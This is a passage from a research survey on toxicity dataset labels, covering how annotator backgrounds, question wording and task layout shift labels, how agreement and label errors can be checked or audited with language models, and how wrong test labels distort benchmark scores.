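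For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) recruited 828 people to label 6,822 posts about eight groups, including Muslims, women and Jewish people. Three annotators from the group the post was about and three outsiders judged whether each post would be toxic to that group. The insiders' and outsiders' labels differed on 27.5% of posts.

Outsiders called posts toxic more often overall, particularly posts about women, LGBTQ people and Jewish people, but they more often missed harm in posts about Asians. A user who knows only that outsiders labelled the posts therefore cannot assume that the labels understate toxicity.

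The two sides' ratings differed by more than chance, but the headline figure again includes some chance disagreement. If 30% of people would call a post toxic, majority labels from two random panels of three would differ about a third of the time. The posts were also machine-generated, and 4,302 of them appeared within machine-written conversations, so the rate may not hold for real comments.

Researchers cannot make such comparisons with the original annotators of Civil Comments because their backgrounds are unpublished, but they can still study the individual ratings. In *Bias Discovery within Human Raters*, Marchiori Manerba, Guidotti and colleagues (2022) proposed a preliminary method to look for bias in Jigsaw's data by examining how individual annotators rated comments on sensitive topics. This method could find, for example, an annotator who is unusually lenient about insults to Muslims.

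### Beliefs

Some of the strongest associations are with annotators' beliefs. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 people in the United States to rate 15 posts and then fill in questionnaires about their attitudes. Five posts were hostile to Black people, five were in African American English (a group of dialects common among Black Americans) and five contained swearing.

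Annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs found the anti-Black posts less offensive, with a correlation of −0.51. Those who believed more strongly that hate speech does harm found them more offensive, with a correlation of 0.45. Race predicted the ratings much less well. Black annotators rated these posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average and white annotators 3.59, a gap of 0.30 standard deviations. Since only 13% of the annotators were Black, this gap corresponds to a correlation of about 0.10. Racist beliefs therefore accounted for about 26% of the variation in annotators' average ratings of these posts, and race for about 1%. The researchers had also expected white annotators to find the posts in African American English more offensive than Black annotators did, but found no significant difference.

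The first study probably exaggerates these effects because its fifteen posts were hand-picked. In a second study, designed to resemble ordinary dataset labelling, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six ratings per post. The associations between beliefs and ratings of anti-Black posts were in the same direction but weaker, with a coefficient of −0.13 between racist beliefs and offensiveness ratings. The second study used a different statistical model and measured each belief with a single question, so its coefficient is not directly comparable with the first study's.

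Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues note that some makers of hate speech datasets deliberately chose crowdworkers with liberal views. Their labels could differ from those of a conservative panel with the same demographic profile, and a table of annotators' ages and genders would not show the political difference between the two panels.

### Can demographics predict an individual's labels?

Group differences can be real and still be of little use for predicting an individual annotator's label. Suppose 41% of LGBTQ+ annotators and 30% of other annotators would call a comment toxic. The best guess for an annotator from either group is "not toxic". If 16% of annotators are LGBTQ+, group membership accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the answers.

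*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) tested whether annotators' demographic traits improve predictions of their ratings, using 111,780 of the ratings that Kumar and colleagues had collected from 5,002 people. The fallacy in the title is to assume that what holds for a group on average holds for each member. The basic model learned each annotator's habits from that person's ratings. A second version added a component shared by everyone of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation, with each trait tested separately. A third version had the same components but assigned annotators to groups at random.

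Using the real groups did not significantly improve predictions over the basic model or the random groups. When predicting women's ratings, for example, the basic model had a macro F1 score of 62.23 out of 100, compared with 62.25 for the version with real gender groups and 62.41 for the version with random groups. Macro F1 gives equal weight to performance on toxic and non-toxic ratings.

The paper's figure of 70% toxic ratings looks wrong, because Kumar and colleagues report that for more than half of all comments, at least three of the five participants chose "not at all toxic". The researchers may have swapped the toxic and non-toxic shares. Macro F1 treats the two classes alike, so a swap would not affect the comparison.

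*Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (Zhang and Çöltekin, 2026) used ratings from the same survey and reached the opposite conclusion. Zhang and Çöltekin gave the model each annotator's whole profile, including politics, income and the importance of religion. A model with a separate component for each annotator but no demographic information had an F1 score of 0.543 (on a scale from 0 to 1). A simple list of demographic traits raised the score to 0.616, and their own method raised it to 0.645. They argue that Orlikowski and colleagues found no benefit because about 20 ratings per person are too few to train a separate component for each annotator.

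That criticism is reasonable, and people's traits may well matter more in combination than one at a time. But Zhang and Çöltekin split their data by comment, so the same annotators could appear in both the training and test sets. In the categories that Kumar and colleagues report, six traits (age, gender, minority status, LGBTQ+ status, religion and politics) allow 864 combinations, and education and income add many more. With about 4,400 annotators, a full profile can come close to identifying a person, and the model may have learned that person's habits instead of anything general about the group. Shuffling the profiles would help distinguish these explanations. So would testing the model on annotators absent from the training data, which neither study did.

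Kumar and colleagues adjusted the score at which Perspective API counts a comment as toxic, first for each demographic group and then for each individual. Accuracy improved by 22% with the group thresholds and by 86% with the individual ones. Some of the gain for individuals may come from fitting chance patterns in a small number of answers, but the difference suggests that people within a group vary a great deal in what they consider toxic.

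In other recent models, the effect of an annotator's trait depends on the comment. *Who and What?* (2026) reports that the presence of hateful words influenced older annotators' choices more than younger ones'. Ostrowicki and Plisiecki (2026), in *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD*, analysed 44,813 annotation records for comments about people of colour, and tested whether the language associated with high hate speech scores differed between white annotators and annotators of colour. It did, but the difference explained only 1.9% of the variation left after accounting for the pattern the two groups shared and for the difference in their average scores, or about 0.7% of all the variation. The analysis treats records as independent although annotators and comments recur, so its tests probably overstate statistical significance.

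Demographic information is therefore useful for describing a panel, for example to show that it included hardly any members of a group the comments attack. Readers can also combine it with odds ratios from a similar population to estimate whether the panel was likely to be strict. But demographic information cannot replace the individual ratings, and adjusting for it may have little effect. Rebalancing the Wikipedia labels by gender, as Munro suggests, might change few of them, because Kumar and colleagues found no significant gender difference.

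### The wording of the question

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier on a widely used Twitter dataset. It flagged 46% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in English more typical of white Americans. These error rates were measured against the dataset's labels, which were themselves correlated with dialect. The researchers suspected that annotators had judged tweets without considering the writer's dialect.

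To test this, they collected new labels for 1,351 tweets, with five annotators per tweet under each of three conditions. One set of annotators saw only the tweet. A second also saw its likely dialect, as estimated by software, and a third received instructions to consider the writer's likely race. The annotators judged whether each tweet could be offensive to anyone. For tweets in African American English, they answered "yes" 42.5% of the time without extra information, 33.1% with the dialect and 30.1% with the instructions about race. The lower figures are not necessarily more accurate, since annotators may have wanted to avoid appearing prejudiced.

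Changing the question had a larger effect than either prompt. Among annotators who saw only the tweets, 26.9% of answers said that a tweet in African American English was offensive "to you", while 42.5% said that it could offend anyone. A dataset could record the answers to either question in a column headed "offensive", and a user who had only that column would not know which question the annotators had answered.

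Giving annotators a definition does not necessarily make them agree more. Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, showed 20 German tweets about refugees to 56 people, 25 of whom also saw Twitter's definition of hateful conduct. Those who saw the definition labelled 33% of the tweets as hate speech and the others labelled 40%, but in so small a study the difference could easily be chance. Agreement (alpha) was between 0.18 and 0.29 across the groups and questions, and the definition did not consistently improve it. A short definition did not raise agreement in Röttger and colleagues' experiment either.

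The definition did affect answers to a separate question, whether Twitter should ban the tweet. With the definition, 33% of answers were "yes", compared with 18% without it. People who had read the definition gave the same answer to both questions 96% of the time, apparently because they used the definition as the standard for what to ban.

Annotators may also answer differently when asked whether a comment has a property than when asked whether it breaks a rule against that property. In *Judging facts, judging norms* (2023), Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues collected 20 judgements on each of 2,000 comments under each approach. One group said whether each of three features was present, and the researchers counted a violation if any was. The other group read the rule and decided whether the comment broke it.

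People found fewer violations when they applied the rule themselves. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for comments, and between 15 and 20 for pictures of meals and dogs judged against similar invented rules. The evidence about particular comments is weaker, because the gap was statistically significant for only 3.5% of them, and a test at the 5% level can produce that many false positives. A site that trains a classifier on judgements about a property and then uses it to enforce a rule would probably remove somewhat too many comments, but the study doesn't identify which comments would be affected.

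### The layout of the task

Labels can change with the screen layout, even when the definitions are identical. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, randomly assigned 917 annotators to five layouts for labelling the same 3,000 tweets. Annotators who saw "hate speech", "offensive language" and "neither" on a single screen marked 26.8% of tweets as hate speech. Those who went through all their tweets for hate speech first, and then again for offensive language, marked 33.5%. The researchers suspect that the single screen is the most common layout because it needs fewer clicks.

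Majority labels for hate speech from different layouts agreed with an alpha of only 0.48 to 0.60. Some of the disagreement must be chance, because three people judged each tweet in each layout and the researchers did not repeat any layout with new annotators. The labels for offensive language give better evidence that the layout had an effect. Labels from the single-screen layout agreed with those from the other four layouts at an alpha of 0.63 to 0.66, while those four agreed with one another at 0.70 to 0.74.

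Annotation layout had a modest effect on classifiers. Hate speech classifiers trained on labels from each layout had a balanced accuracy (average accuracy across the two classes) of 0.68 to 0.70 on a combined test set. They did no better on test labels from their own layout than on labels from the others.

Kern and colleagues wrote in 2023 that nobody yet knew whether language models used as annotators would be open to the same influence. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) tested this by having seven models label the same 3,000 tweets under 12 task designs. The designs varied the order of the questions, whether the models answered them together or separately, and whether they also reported their confidence. With three runs per design, this produced about 756,000 labels each for hate speech and offensive language. As the title indicates, the models were reliable but sensitive to the design.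 Dataset users therefore still need to know how the task was set up when a model replaces crowdworkers.

### Annotators and instructions together

Converting some of these results to odds ratios gives a rough comparison of their size. The studies used different comments and labels, so small differences between the rows mean little.

| Comparison | Label | Odds ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| LGBTQ+ participants and others | at least moderately toxic | 1.64 | Kumar and colleagues |
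| LGBTQ annotators and control group | more toxic on a four-point scale | 1.04 | Goyal and colleagues |
| No dialect information and dialect shown | offensive to anyone | 1.5 | Sap, Card and colleagues |
| "To anyone" and "to you" | offensive | 2.0 | Sap, Card and colleagues |
| Separate pass for hate speech and single screen | hate speech | 1.4 | Kern and colleagues |

Changing the task can thus affect labels about as much as the larger differences between demographic groups. It may affect a finished dataset more, because every annotator sees the changed question, while only some belong to any one group.

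Instructions may partly explain why the two figures for LGBTQ annotators differ. Kumar and colleagues encouraged participants to use their own judgement. Goyal and colleagues supplied Jigsaw's definition of toxicity and recruited only people who scored at least 75% on screening questions, giving priority to the highest scorers. The screening may have excluded people with a different idea of toxicity, although it left out ambiguous examples about the two identity groups. But Goyal and colleagues' annotators were also all between 18 and 35, and the comments they labelled came from news sites instead of social media, so the screening and the definition may not be the main reason for the difference.

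Röttger and colleagues' experiment makes it plausible that detailed guidelines reduce the effect of annotators' backgrounds, because annotators who followed such guidelines agreed closely. But their groups of 20 were too small to compare people of different backgrounds. A direct test would give several demographic groups the same comments under both loose and detailed guidelines. Without such a test, a user who knows a panel's demographics but not its guidelines can't tell how much the annotators' backgrounds probably affected the labels.

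## Can label quality be checked when the annotation records are missing?

Users can check some aspects of label quality. If the files show how many annotators voted each way on a comment, a user can calculate how much the annotators agreed. Without the votes, a user can ask new people to label some of the comments, or run software that looks for labels that seem out of place. These methods show how consistent the labels are and where other people or models would choose differently, but users can't tell which labels break the original guidelines if nobody outside the project has seen those guidelines.

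### Agreement and majority labels

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. The table gives the votes for toxic and not toxic in two imaginary datasets, each with four comments labeled by three annotators. The annotators are unanimous in one dataset and divided in the other.

| Comment | Unanimous annotators | Divided annotators | Majority label in both datasets |
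|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3–0 | 2–1 | toxic |
| B | 3–0 | 2–1 | toxic |
| C | 0–3 | 1–2 | not toxic |
| D | 0–3 | 1–2 | not toxic |

Each dataset has six votes for toxic and six for not toxic. For any one vote, six of the other 11 are of the opposite kind, so expected disagreement is 6/11, or about 0.545. The unanimous annotators never disagree about a comment, so their alpha is 1 − 0/0.545 = 1. In the divided group, two of the three pairs of annotators disagree about each comment, so observed disagreement is 2/3 and alpha is 1 − 0.667/0.545, or about −0.22. A negative alpha means that annotators disagreed more often than they would if votes were paired at random.

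Three annotators could therefore have produced the four majority labels by agreeing perfectly or by disagreeing as much as those labels allow. A user who has only majority labels cannot calculate alpha.

A user can calculate agreement from the vote counts for each comment without knowing who cast each vote. Civil Comments includes these counts. *Modeling Subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in Toxic Comment Identification* (Dutta, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) reports agreement for the dataset, calculated several years after its release, of 0.136 for toxicity, 0.208 for insults and 0.222 for profanity. All three are far below the 0.45 for personal attacks on Wikipedia. A user could also calculate agreement for toxicity in the Kaggle Toxic Comment data, but not for the subtypes, which have only majority labels.

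Annotator-level labels reveal more than counts do. *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (Arhin, Baldini and colleagues, 2021) examined these labels in HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 social media posts with three annotators each. One person had labeled 5,730 of the posts (28%). The paper also found an annotator who had labeled one crude insult normal and a similar one offensive.

### High agreement between like-minded annotators

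Two studies from 2025 report much higher agreement than is usual for crowdworkers. For *Large Language Models for Toxic Language Detection in Low-Resource Balkan Languages*, Muminovic and Kadric Muminovic (2025) labelled 4,500 YouTube and TikTok comments themselves. They chose the same label for 94% of the comments, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.87. For *Moderating Harm*, Muminovic (2025) and one other person labelled 5,080 YouTube comments, with a reported kappa of 0.83. By comparison, Pachinger and colleagues cite an alpha of 0.51 for the Social Bias Inference Corpus, a crowdsourced dataset.

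The gap doesn't show that the two pairs produced better labels. Co-authors who planned a study together probably share assumptions about toxicity that a stranger would not, and they may also share sources of error. Some of the comments in *Moderating Harm* were in Arabic and Indonesian, and the annotators relied partly on translations and on advice from fluent speakers. If both annotators used the same faulty translation of an insult, they would agree on the wrong label.

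The published figures in *Moderating Harm* are also inconsistent. The annotators agreed on 91.0% of comments, and 26.3% of the final labels were "harmful". Two labels drawn at random from such data would differ about 39% of the time, so 9% observed disagreement gives a kappa of about 0.77. Even if half the comments had been harmful, kappa would be no more than 0.82. At least one figure must be wrong, and a reader would need each annotator's labels to find out which.

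A simple rule can raise agreement without improving the labels. Arhin and colleagues themselves relabelled 100 comments from Civil Comments under several rules, including a "strict" and a "relaxed" one. The strict rule counted a comment as offensive if it contained any word the annotator considered offensive, while the relaxed rule let annotators judge the comment as a whole. All five annotators agreed on 82% of comments under the strict rule and 64% under the relaxed one. But the strict rule would miss an insult in polite language, so anyone who wanted to detect rudeness would prefer the labels with lower agreement. The rule made little or no difference to agreement on samples from two other datasets, perhaps because they contained far more offensive posts.

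Experience does not guarantee agreement either. Dutta and colleagues gave 50 comments to six annotators with at least five years' experience of subjective labelling and to four with one year's experience. Alpha for toxicity was 0.269 in the more experienced group and 0.400 in the less experienced group. For profanity, it was 0.586 and 0.813. The researchers had chosen comments with varying levels of earlier disagreement, so these figures do not describe ordinary comments, but both groups agreed more on profanity than on toxicity. Jo and Wojcieszak (2025) saw a similar pattern in *MetaHarm*, where trained students classified YouTube videos by type of harm. They agreed 87% of the time about addictive content, such as gambling, and 59% about hate and harassment.

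### Do annotators repeat their own labels?

Alpha measures agreement between different annotators. Dataset makers rarely report intra-annotator agreement, which measures whether one person gives the same comment the same label on two occasions.

Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, asked German speakers who were fluent in English to label 96 texts, half in German and half in English, as hateful or not hateful. At least two weeks later, the annotators labelled the same texts again, with half of them now in the other language. Twenty-eight people finished, and the researchers analysed only the labels from the 22 who had answered every attention check correctly.

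These 22 people repeated their own label 74.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.49. Changing the language did not make them less consistent. The most consistent annotator repeated 91.6% of labels and the least consistent 20.0%. Random answers would match about half the time, so the least consistent annotator may have confused the two answers in one of the rounds, which the attention checks did not detect.

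Different annotators disagreed about a text 35.8% of the time, while the same annotator contradicted an earlier label 25.5% of the time. Most of the disagreement between people might therefore have arisen even if one person had supplied both labels. Many annotators seem to have no settled opinion about borderline texts, so a split vote need not reflect a mistake or a settled difference of opinion. The instructions were deliberately brief, and firmer ones might have made the labels more consistent. Abercrombie and colleagues cite a kappa of 0.89 from a project in which experts labelled abusive language under closer supervision. Two members of Arhin's team labelled 100 posts twice, at least a week apart, and repeated 91% of their labels on average.

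Combining votes made the labels more stable. The majority label stayed the same for 88.4% of texts, with a kappa of 0.77. But that majority came from 22 people. Civil Comments typically has three or four annotators per comment, so its majority labels would be less stable.

The dataset's makers had reported almost perfect agreement between the two annotators who originally labelled the texts. The new annotators' majority label matched the original label for only 71.7% of the texts, with a kappa of 0.44. Half of the texts were read in translation, but this explains little of the mismatch, because the match for the English versions was only 74.0%. The near-perfect agreement between two people was a poor guide to whether a larger group would choose the same labels, which is a reason for caution about the two YouTube studies.

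A user can rarely measure intra-annotator agreement in an existing dataset, because some annotators must have judged the same comment twice and the files must include both answers.

### New labels for old comments

A dataset can be re-annotated even when it has no annotation record, as Smetanin's check of the Russian comments showed. Pachinger and colleagues re-annotated 1,983 comments from the Kaggle Toxic Comment data. Their annotators were master's students in data science, mostly aged 19 to 26 and from Eastern Europe. Each labelled about 200 comments in an hour and a half to two hours, or about one every 30 seconds. The guidelines defined a toxic comment as an insult or an incitement to hate or violence, a narrower definition than Jigsaw's.

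The students' alpha was 0.57. It rose to 0.64 after the researchers combined the votes and discarded comments on which the panel leaned only slightly towards "not toxic", although no annotator had changed a label. A user who sees only the higher figure could easily overestimate how well the annotators agreed.

The new labels broadly matched Jigsaw's. The largest group of disagreements was 155 comments that Jigsaw had labelled toxic but the new panel considered neither toxic nor vulgar. The panel was fairly sure about these, because in the new labelling a comment counted as non-toxic only if at most one annotator had called it toxic.

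The researchers reviewed 50 of the 155 by hand. They judged 14 plainly non-toxic and 12 open to reasonable disagreement. Another eight seemed toxic under a broader definition than theirs, for example because they accused someone of lying. Several others contained swearing or slang, or gave too little context. One was toxic even under the new definition, so the new panel had mislabelled it.

If the 50 comments were selected at random, about 43 of the 155 would be plainly non-toxic, with a plausible range of roughly 30 to 60. This should not be treated as an error rate for the whole dataset, because the researchers deliberately chose comments that Jigsaw labelled toxic or insulting but nothing worse. Their sample therefore contained many mild cases and left out the severe ones. The 14 labels may also not all be errors. The reviewers judged the comments by their own idea of toxicity, and Jigsaw's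 original instructions may have included something that they did not.

A second review by the same researchers helps separate mistakes from differences of opinion. They examined 60 comments that three annotators had called toxic and two had not. In 46 they found something subjective, such as borderline rudeness. Some of these insulted a person's edits instead of the person, which readers may take less seriously. They judged seven comments to be definite insults or incitement and four to be definitely not toxic, so somebody on the panel had probably made a mistake in about 11 cases, or 18% of the divided comments. This is close to the result for chatbot answers, where pure error explained fewer than a quarter of disagreements. The review reflects one team's judgement of a small sample, but the sample comes from toxicity data.

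#### The trouble with percentage agreement

High agreement between old and new labels can also be misleading. Arhin and colleagues drew their 100 comments at random from Civil Comments (they call the dataset "Jigsaw" and link to the wrong Kaggle competition, but their figure of 1.8 million comments identifies it). Their new labels under the relaxed rule matched 92% of the originals. But only nine of the original labels were "offensive", so marking all 100 comments as normal would have matched 91%.

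The published totals show how the new panel judged the nine comments originally labelled offensive. The panel rated six comments offensive and 93 normal, and was undecided on one. With those totals, 92 matches are possible only if the panel upheld four of the nine offensive labels and rejected five. Kappa, which measures agreement after allowing for chance, is then about 0.46. On 100 posts from the Social Bias Inference Corpus, of which 60 were originally labelled offensive, the match was lower, at 86%, but kappa works out higher, at about 0.73.

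Nine comments are too few to estimate how often the toxic labels are wrong. A user who wants a reliable estimate should draw a few hundred comments with each label at random, relabel them, and weight the results by each label's share of the dataset.

Old and new labels may also differ because toxicity is hard to judge consistently. Dutta and colleagues allowed for this with cross-replication reliability, a version of kappa that measures agreement between people in different groups. A normalised version divides this by the geometric mean of the agreement within each group, so a value of 1 means that people in different groups agree about as well as people in the same group. The two pools of experienced annotators scored 1.07 with each other, and 0.73 and 0.85 with the original Civil Comments annotators. The original annotators agreed so little with one another that a new panel could not have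 matched them closely. The normalised scores suggest that the experienced annotators' idea of toxicity was similar to theirs but not the same.

#### Re-annotation with the original guidelines

*Digital Guardians* (2025) describes a check under better conditions. Four people who had worked on HOCON34k, a dataset of German newspaper comments, and knew its guidelines relabelled 91 comments from the test set. Each disagreed with between 16 and 26 of the existing labels, but there were only five labels that all four considered wrong. They also differed widely on whether they had enough context to judge accurately, each marking between 18 and 45 of the comments as lacking it.

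These annotators knew the guidelines, so the five cases are probably label errors. The paper projects between 78 and 96 errors in the full test set of 1,592 comments, at 90% confidence, but that range is much too narrow. If the 91 comments were a random sample, five errors would give a standard 90% interval of about 2% to 11%, or roughly 35 to 180 errors in the full test set.

Researchers who lack usable guidelines have to choose another standard. In *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025), three of the authors relabelled a hate speech dataset using the United Nations definition, partly because datasets define hate speech differently. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.52, compared with 0.68 for stance on an issue and 0.71 for sentiment. Such labels are useful because their definition is known, but they can't be used to test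 the original labels.

### Automated searches for errors

Relabelling two million comments by hand would be very expensive, so researchers have developed software that flags the comments most likely to be mislabelled. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) applied one such method, confident learning, to ten well-known image, text and audio datasets, none of which was a toxicity dataset.

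The method starts by training a classifier on the existing labels. It uses cross-validation, training on part of the data and predicting labels for the rest, so that the classifier is never tested on an example it was trained on. From the predictions, the method estimates how often examples that truly belong to one class are labeled as another, and hence how many labels are wrong in total. It then ranks the examples by the predicted probability of the existing label minus that of the most likely alternative, lowest first. For example, if a comment is labeled "not toxic" but the classifier gives it a 92% chance of being toxic, its score is 0.08 − 0.92 = −0.84, which puts it near the top of the list. If the method estimates 500 errors, it flags the 500 lowest-scoring comments.

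Northcutt and colleagues showed each flagged example to five crowdworkers and counted its label as wrong if fewer than three upheld it. On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the flagged errors. In a dataset of 25,000 film reviews labelled as positive or negative, they confirmed 725 of the 1,310 flagged errors, so at least 2.9% of the labels were wrong. The average error rate across the ten datasets was at least 3.3%.

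The true error rate can be much higher, because the software also misses errors. Experts reviewed a sample of flagged and unflagged images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They found problems with about 41% of the flagged labels and 16% of the others. Because 89% of the images were unflagged, most of the problems were among them, and Northcutt and colleagues raised their estimate of ImageNet's error rate from 6% to nearly 20%. More than half of the problems in the unflagged group were images for which two labels were correct. Still, an audit that checks only flagged examples can give only a minimum estimate of the error rate.

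Confident learning assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends on the true class and not on the particular example, and toxicity labels violate this assumption. Sap, Card and colleagues found that annotators were more likely to call a tweet in African American English offensive when they did not know the dialect. A classifier trained on such labels would learn the same tendency and confidently predict the mistaken labels, so confident learning would miss many of them and might even flag correct labels as errors. The method is good at finding isolated mistakes, such as misclicks, but is poor at finding systematic errors like these.

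Correcting the errors barely changed the ranking of 34 image classifiers on the whole ImageNet test set, but the ranking changed drastically on the images whose labels the workers had corrected. On those images, NASNet, a large model, fell from first under the original labels to 29th under the corrected ones, and the small ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models had learned to reproduce systematic labelling errors. If 9% of the images had been mislabelled instead of 2.9%, ResNet-18 would have overtaken the larger ResNet-50 on the whole corrected test set.

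When toxicity labels are yes/no, correcting them reverses the ranking of models on the corrected examples, because each correction flips whether a model's answer counts as right. A model that scored 80% on those examples before the correction must score 20% afterwards. Only a change in the ranking over the full test set would matter to someone choosing a classifier.

### Audits by language models

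Language models can flag suspicious labels without being trained on the dataset. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), Nahum, Calderon and colleagues combined the answers of four models, each given four different prompts, and compared the result with the existing labels. Their datasets concerned factual consistency, meaning whether one text supports another. When the combined answer differed from the original label, two of the researchers judged the example without seeing the label or the models' answer.

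Between 6% and 21% of the labels were found to be wrong, depending on the dataset. When the models' confidence exceeded 95%, more than two-thirds of the disputed labels were wrong. Correcting the labels moved GPT-4 from third to first among nine models and DeBERTa-v3, a smaller model, from second to eighth.

The blind review makes the individual corrections credible, but the procedure favoured the language models. The experts reviewed only cases where the models disagreed with the label, so every correction brought the labels closer to the models' answers. Errors that the models shared with the original annotators stayed in the data and were still scored as correct. For a fair comparison, the experts would also have had to review some examples where the models and the labels agreed.

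Researchers have found labelling mistakes in toxicity data in a similar way. *Exploring ChatGPT for Toxicity Detection in GitHub* (2023) reports 46 human errors among the comments that ChatGPT appeared to have misclassified. The list is useful for correcting labels, but it doesn't cover comments that ChatGPT and the annotators both mislabelled.

Toxicity labels are also harder to audit than factual consistency labels, because an expert can't settle a dispute by consulting a source text. The direction of the apparent errors also depends on which model is used for the audit. According to *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, models such as Flan-T5 tend to label too little text as abusive, while GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2-Chat label too much. An audit with Flan-T5 could therefore suggest that annotators had been too strict, while an audit of the same data with GPT-3.5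 could suggest that they had been too lenient.

*"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) found one such bias in all seven language models it studied, which flagged comments containing "you" as toxic too often. Claude Haiku 5.5 labeled 1.25 million news comments from Civil Comments. Among comments that the majority of crowdworkers considered non-toxic, it flagged 12% of those without "you" or a related form and 51% of those with four or more such words. A single crowdworker flagged 6% and 10% of the same two groups.

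The evidence suggests that the extra flags were not insults the crowdworkers had overlooked. The pattern was just as strong among comments that no annotator had called toxic or insulting. When the researchers replaced "you" with "they" and similar words in clearly non-toxic replies deep in a conversation, the share that Haiku flagged fell from 28.4% to 19.5%. The complaint about the deleted Wikipedia paragraph contains "you" twice, so a model might well flag it for more than the word "lazy".

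On a 5% sample of the data, Haiku flagged 18.8% of the comments the crowd considered non-toxic and did not flag 35% of those the crowd considered toxic. Replacing the original labels with Haiku's would thus change about one in five, mostly from non-toxic to toxic. Overall agreement with the crowd would not expose the problem. When Yue and Vance made two models flag as many comments as the crowd did, a version of Haiku agreed with the crowd more (kappa 0.31) than Gemma did (0.26). Yet Haiku's labels wrongly implied that toxicity rises as a conversation gets deeper, while Gemma's showed a slight fall, as the crowd's did.

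Some researchers let a model overwrite labels without human review. *Towards Generalizable Generic Harmful Speech Datasets for Implicit Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes using GPT-4o to relabel the comments that most influence a classifier's mistakes, replacing the original label wherever GPT-4o's differs. The paper justifies this by the size of the data, about 108,000 rows, but acknowledges that GPT-4 can miss hate aimed at individuals and misread sarcasm. Anyone who later uses such data would need to know whether each label came from a person or the model.

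*Humans Hallucinate Too* (2025) is more cautious. It uses language models to identify "unreasonable" labels but warns that the models do not provide ground truth, and it recommends showing disputed texts to the original annotator again. That works while annotation is under way, but for a 2017 dataset labeled by anonymous crowdworkers, someone else would have to reread the disputed texts.

People can also correct for a model's mistakes statistically. In *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026), a language model labelled the conversations and an automated check flagged its likely errors for human review. Reviewers also examined 5,000 unflagged conversations and found 11 errors, from which the researchers estimated how many remained in the whole collection. They reported an error rate of 0.105% among unflagged conversations, but 11 in 5,000 is 0.22%,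 so they may have weighted the sample. The reviewers judged whether the model's label was correct, which may have made them more likely to accept it than if they had labelled the conversations without seeing it.

Yue and Vance use the model's predictions to decide which comments people should label, choosing each with a known probability. They then use the human labels to correct the predictions. A thousand human labels were enough to reject Haiku's false finding about deeper conversations. The result is an estimate of how the crowd would have labeled the comments, so its quality still depends on the crowd's labels.

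### Facts that stay missing

The table shows what a user can learn from each kind of evidence.

| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Majority labels only | how many comments have each label | how far the annotators agreed |
| Vote counts | agreement, and which comments divided the annotators | whether the same few people caused most of the disagreement |
| Annotator-level labels | each annotator's workload and strictness | why an annotator was strict |
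| Re-annotation of a random sample | how often a new panel chooses a different label under known guidelines | whether the old label followed its own guidelines |
| Confident learning | labels that don't fit the dataset's pattern | mistakes that the annotators made consistently |
| Language models with human review | labels worth a second look | mistakes that the models share with the annotators |

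Users can sometimes guess the original guidelines from the labels. If almost every comment with a swear word is labeled "toxic", the guidelines may have told annotators to mark all swearing. But the annotators may have disliked swearing, or someone may have used a word list without reading the comments. All three would produce much the same labels, but a "toxic" label on a friendly comment with a swear word would be correct only if the guidelines said to mark all swearing.

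Without the records, a user also cannot determine the annotators' first languages, training or pay, how many people the makers excluded, or which comments they discarded before release. A user who needs these facts has to get them from the dataset's makers. If the makers cannot supply them, the user can instead write new guidelines, have people relabel at least the test set, and replace the old labels with the new ones.

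## What can a benchmark score show when the test labels cannot be verified?

A benchmark score measures how often a system's answers match the labels. If some labels are wrong, the score can be higher or lower than the system's true accuracy. How far it is off depends on how many labels are wrong and on whether the system makes the same mistakes as the annotators. Users of an undocumented dataset usually don't know either of these things.

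### Random errors

Suppose a system classifies a share *a* of comments correctly and a share *e* of the benchmark's labels are wrong. Suppose also that errors are equally common among toxic and harmless comments and have nothing to do with the system's own mistakes. The system's answer matches the label if both are right, which has probability a(1 − e), or if both are wrong, which has probability (1 − a)e. So:

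observed accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If 10% of the labels are wrong, a system with a true accuracy of 0.95 scores 0.86 and one with a true accuracy of 0.90 scores 0.82. The better system still comes first, but its lead shrinks from five points to four. Random label errors at rate e multiply every gap by 1 − 2e. To detect a gap that has shrunk to 0.8 of its true size, a user needs about 1.6 times as many test comments (1/0.8²).

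A user who knew the error rate of the labels could work out a model's true accuracy from its score. When the error rate is unknown, a score of 0.86 could mean a true accuracy of 0.86 if every label is right, 0.90 if 5% are wrong, 0.95 if 10% are wrong or 1.00 if 14% are wrong.

Random label errors make any system that beats a coin toss look worse than it is. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) gives a related proof that, under its assumptions, accuracy against combined human labels is a lower bound on accuracy against the truth. A user could treat the score as a cautious estimate only if the system's mistakes are independent of the annotators'.

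### Errors that the system shares

Suppose again that 10% of the labels are wrong. A model that reproduces every error scores 100%, although its true accuracy is 90%, and a perfect model scores 90%, so the benchmark ranks them in the wrong order. If readers don't know how the errors relate to a model's answers, the score could be off by the full error rate in either direction. A score of 86% could then mean a true accuracy anywhere from 76% to 96%.

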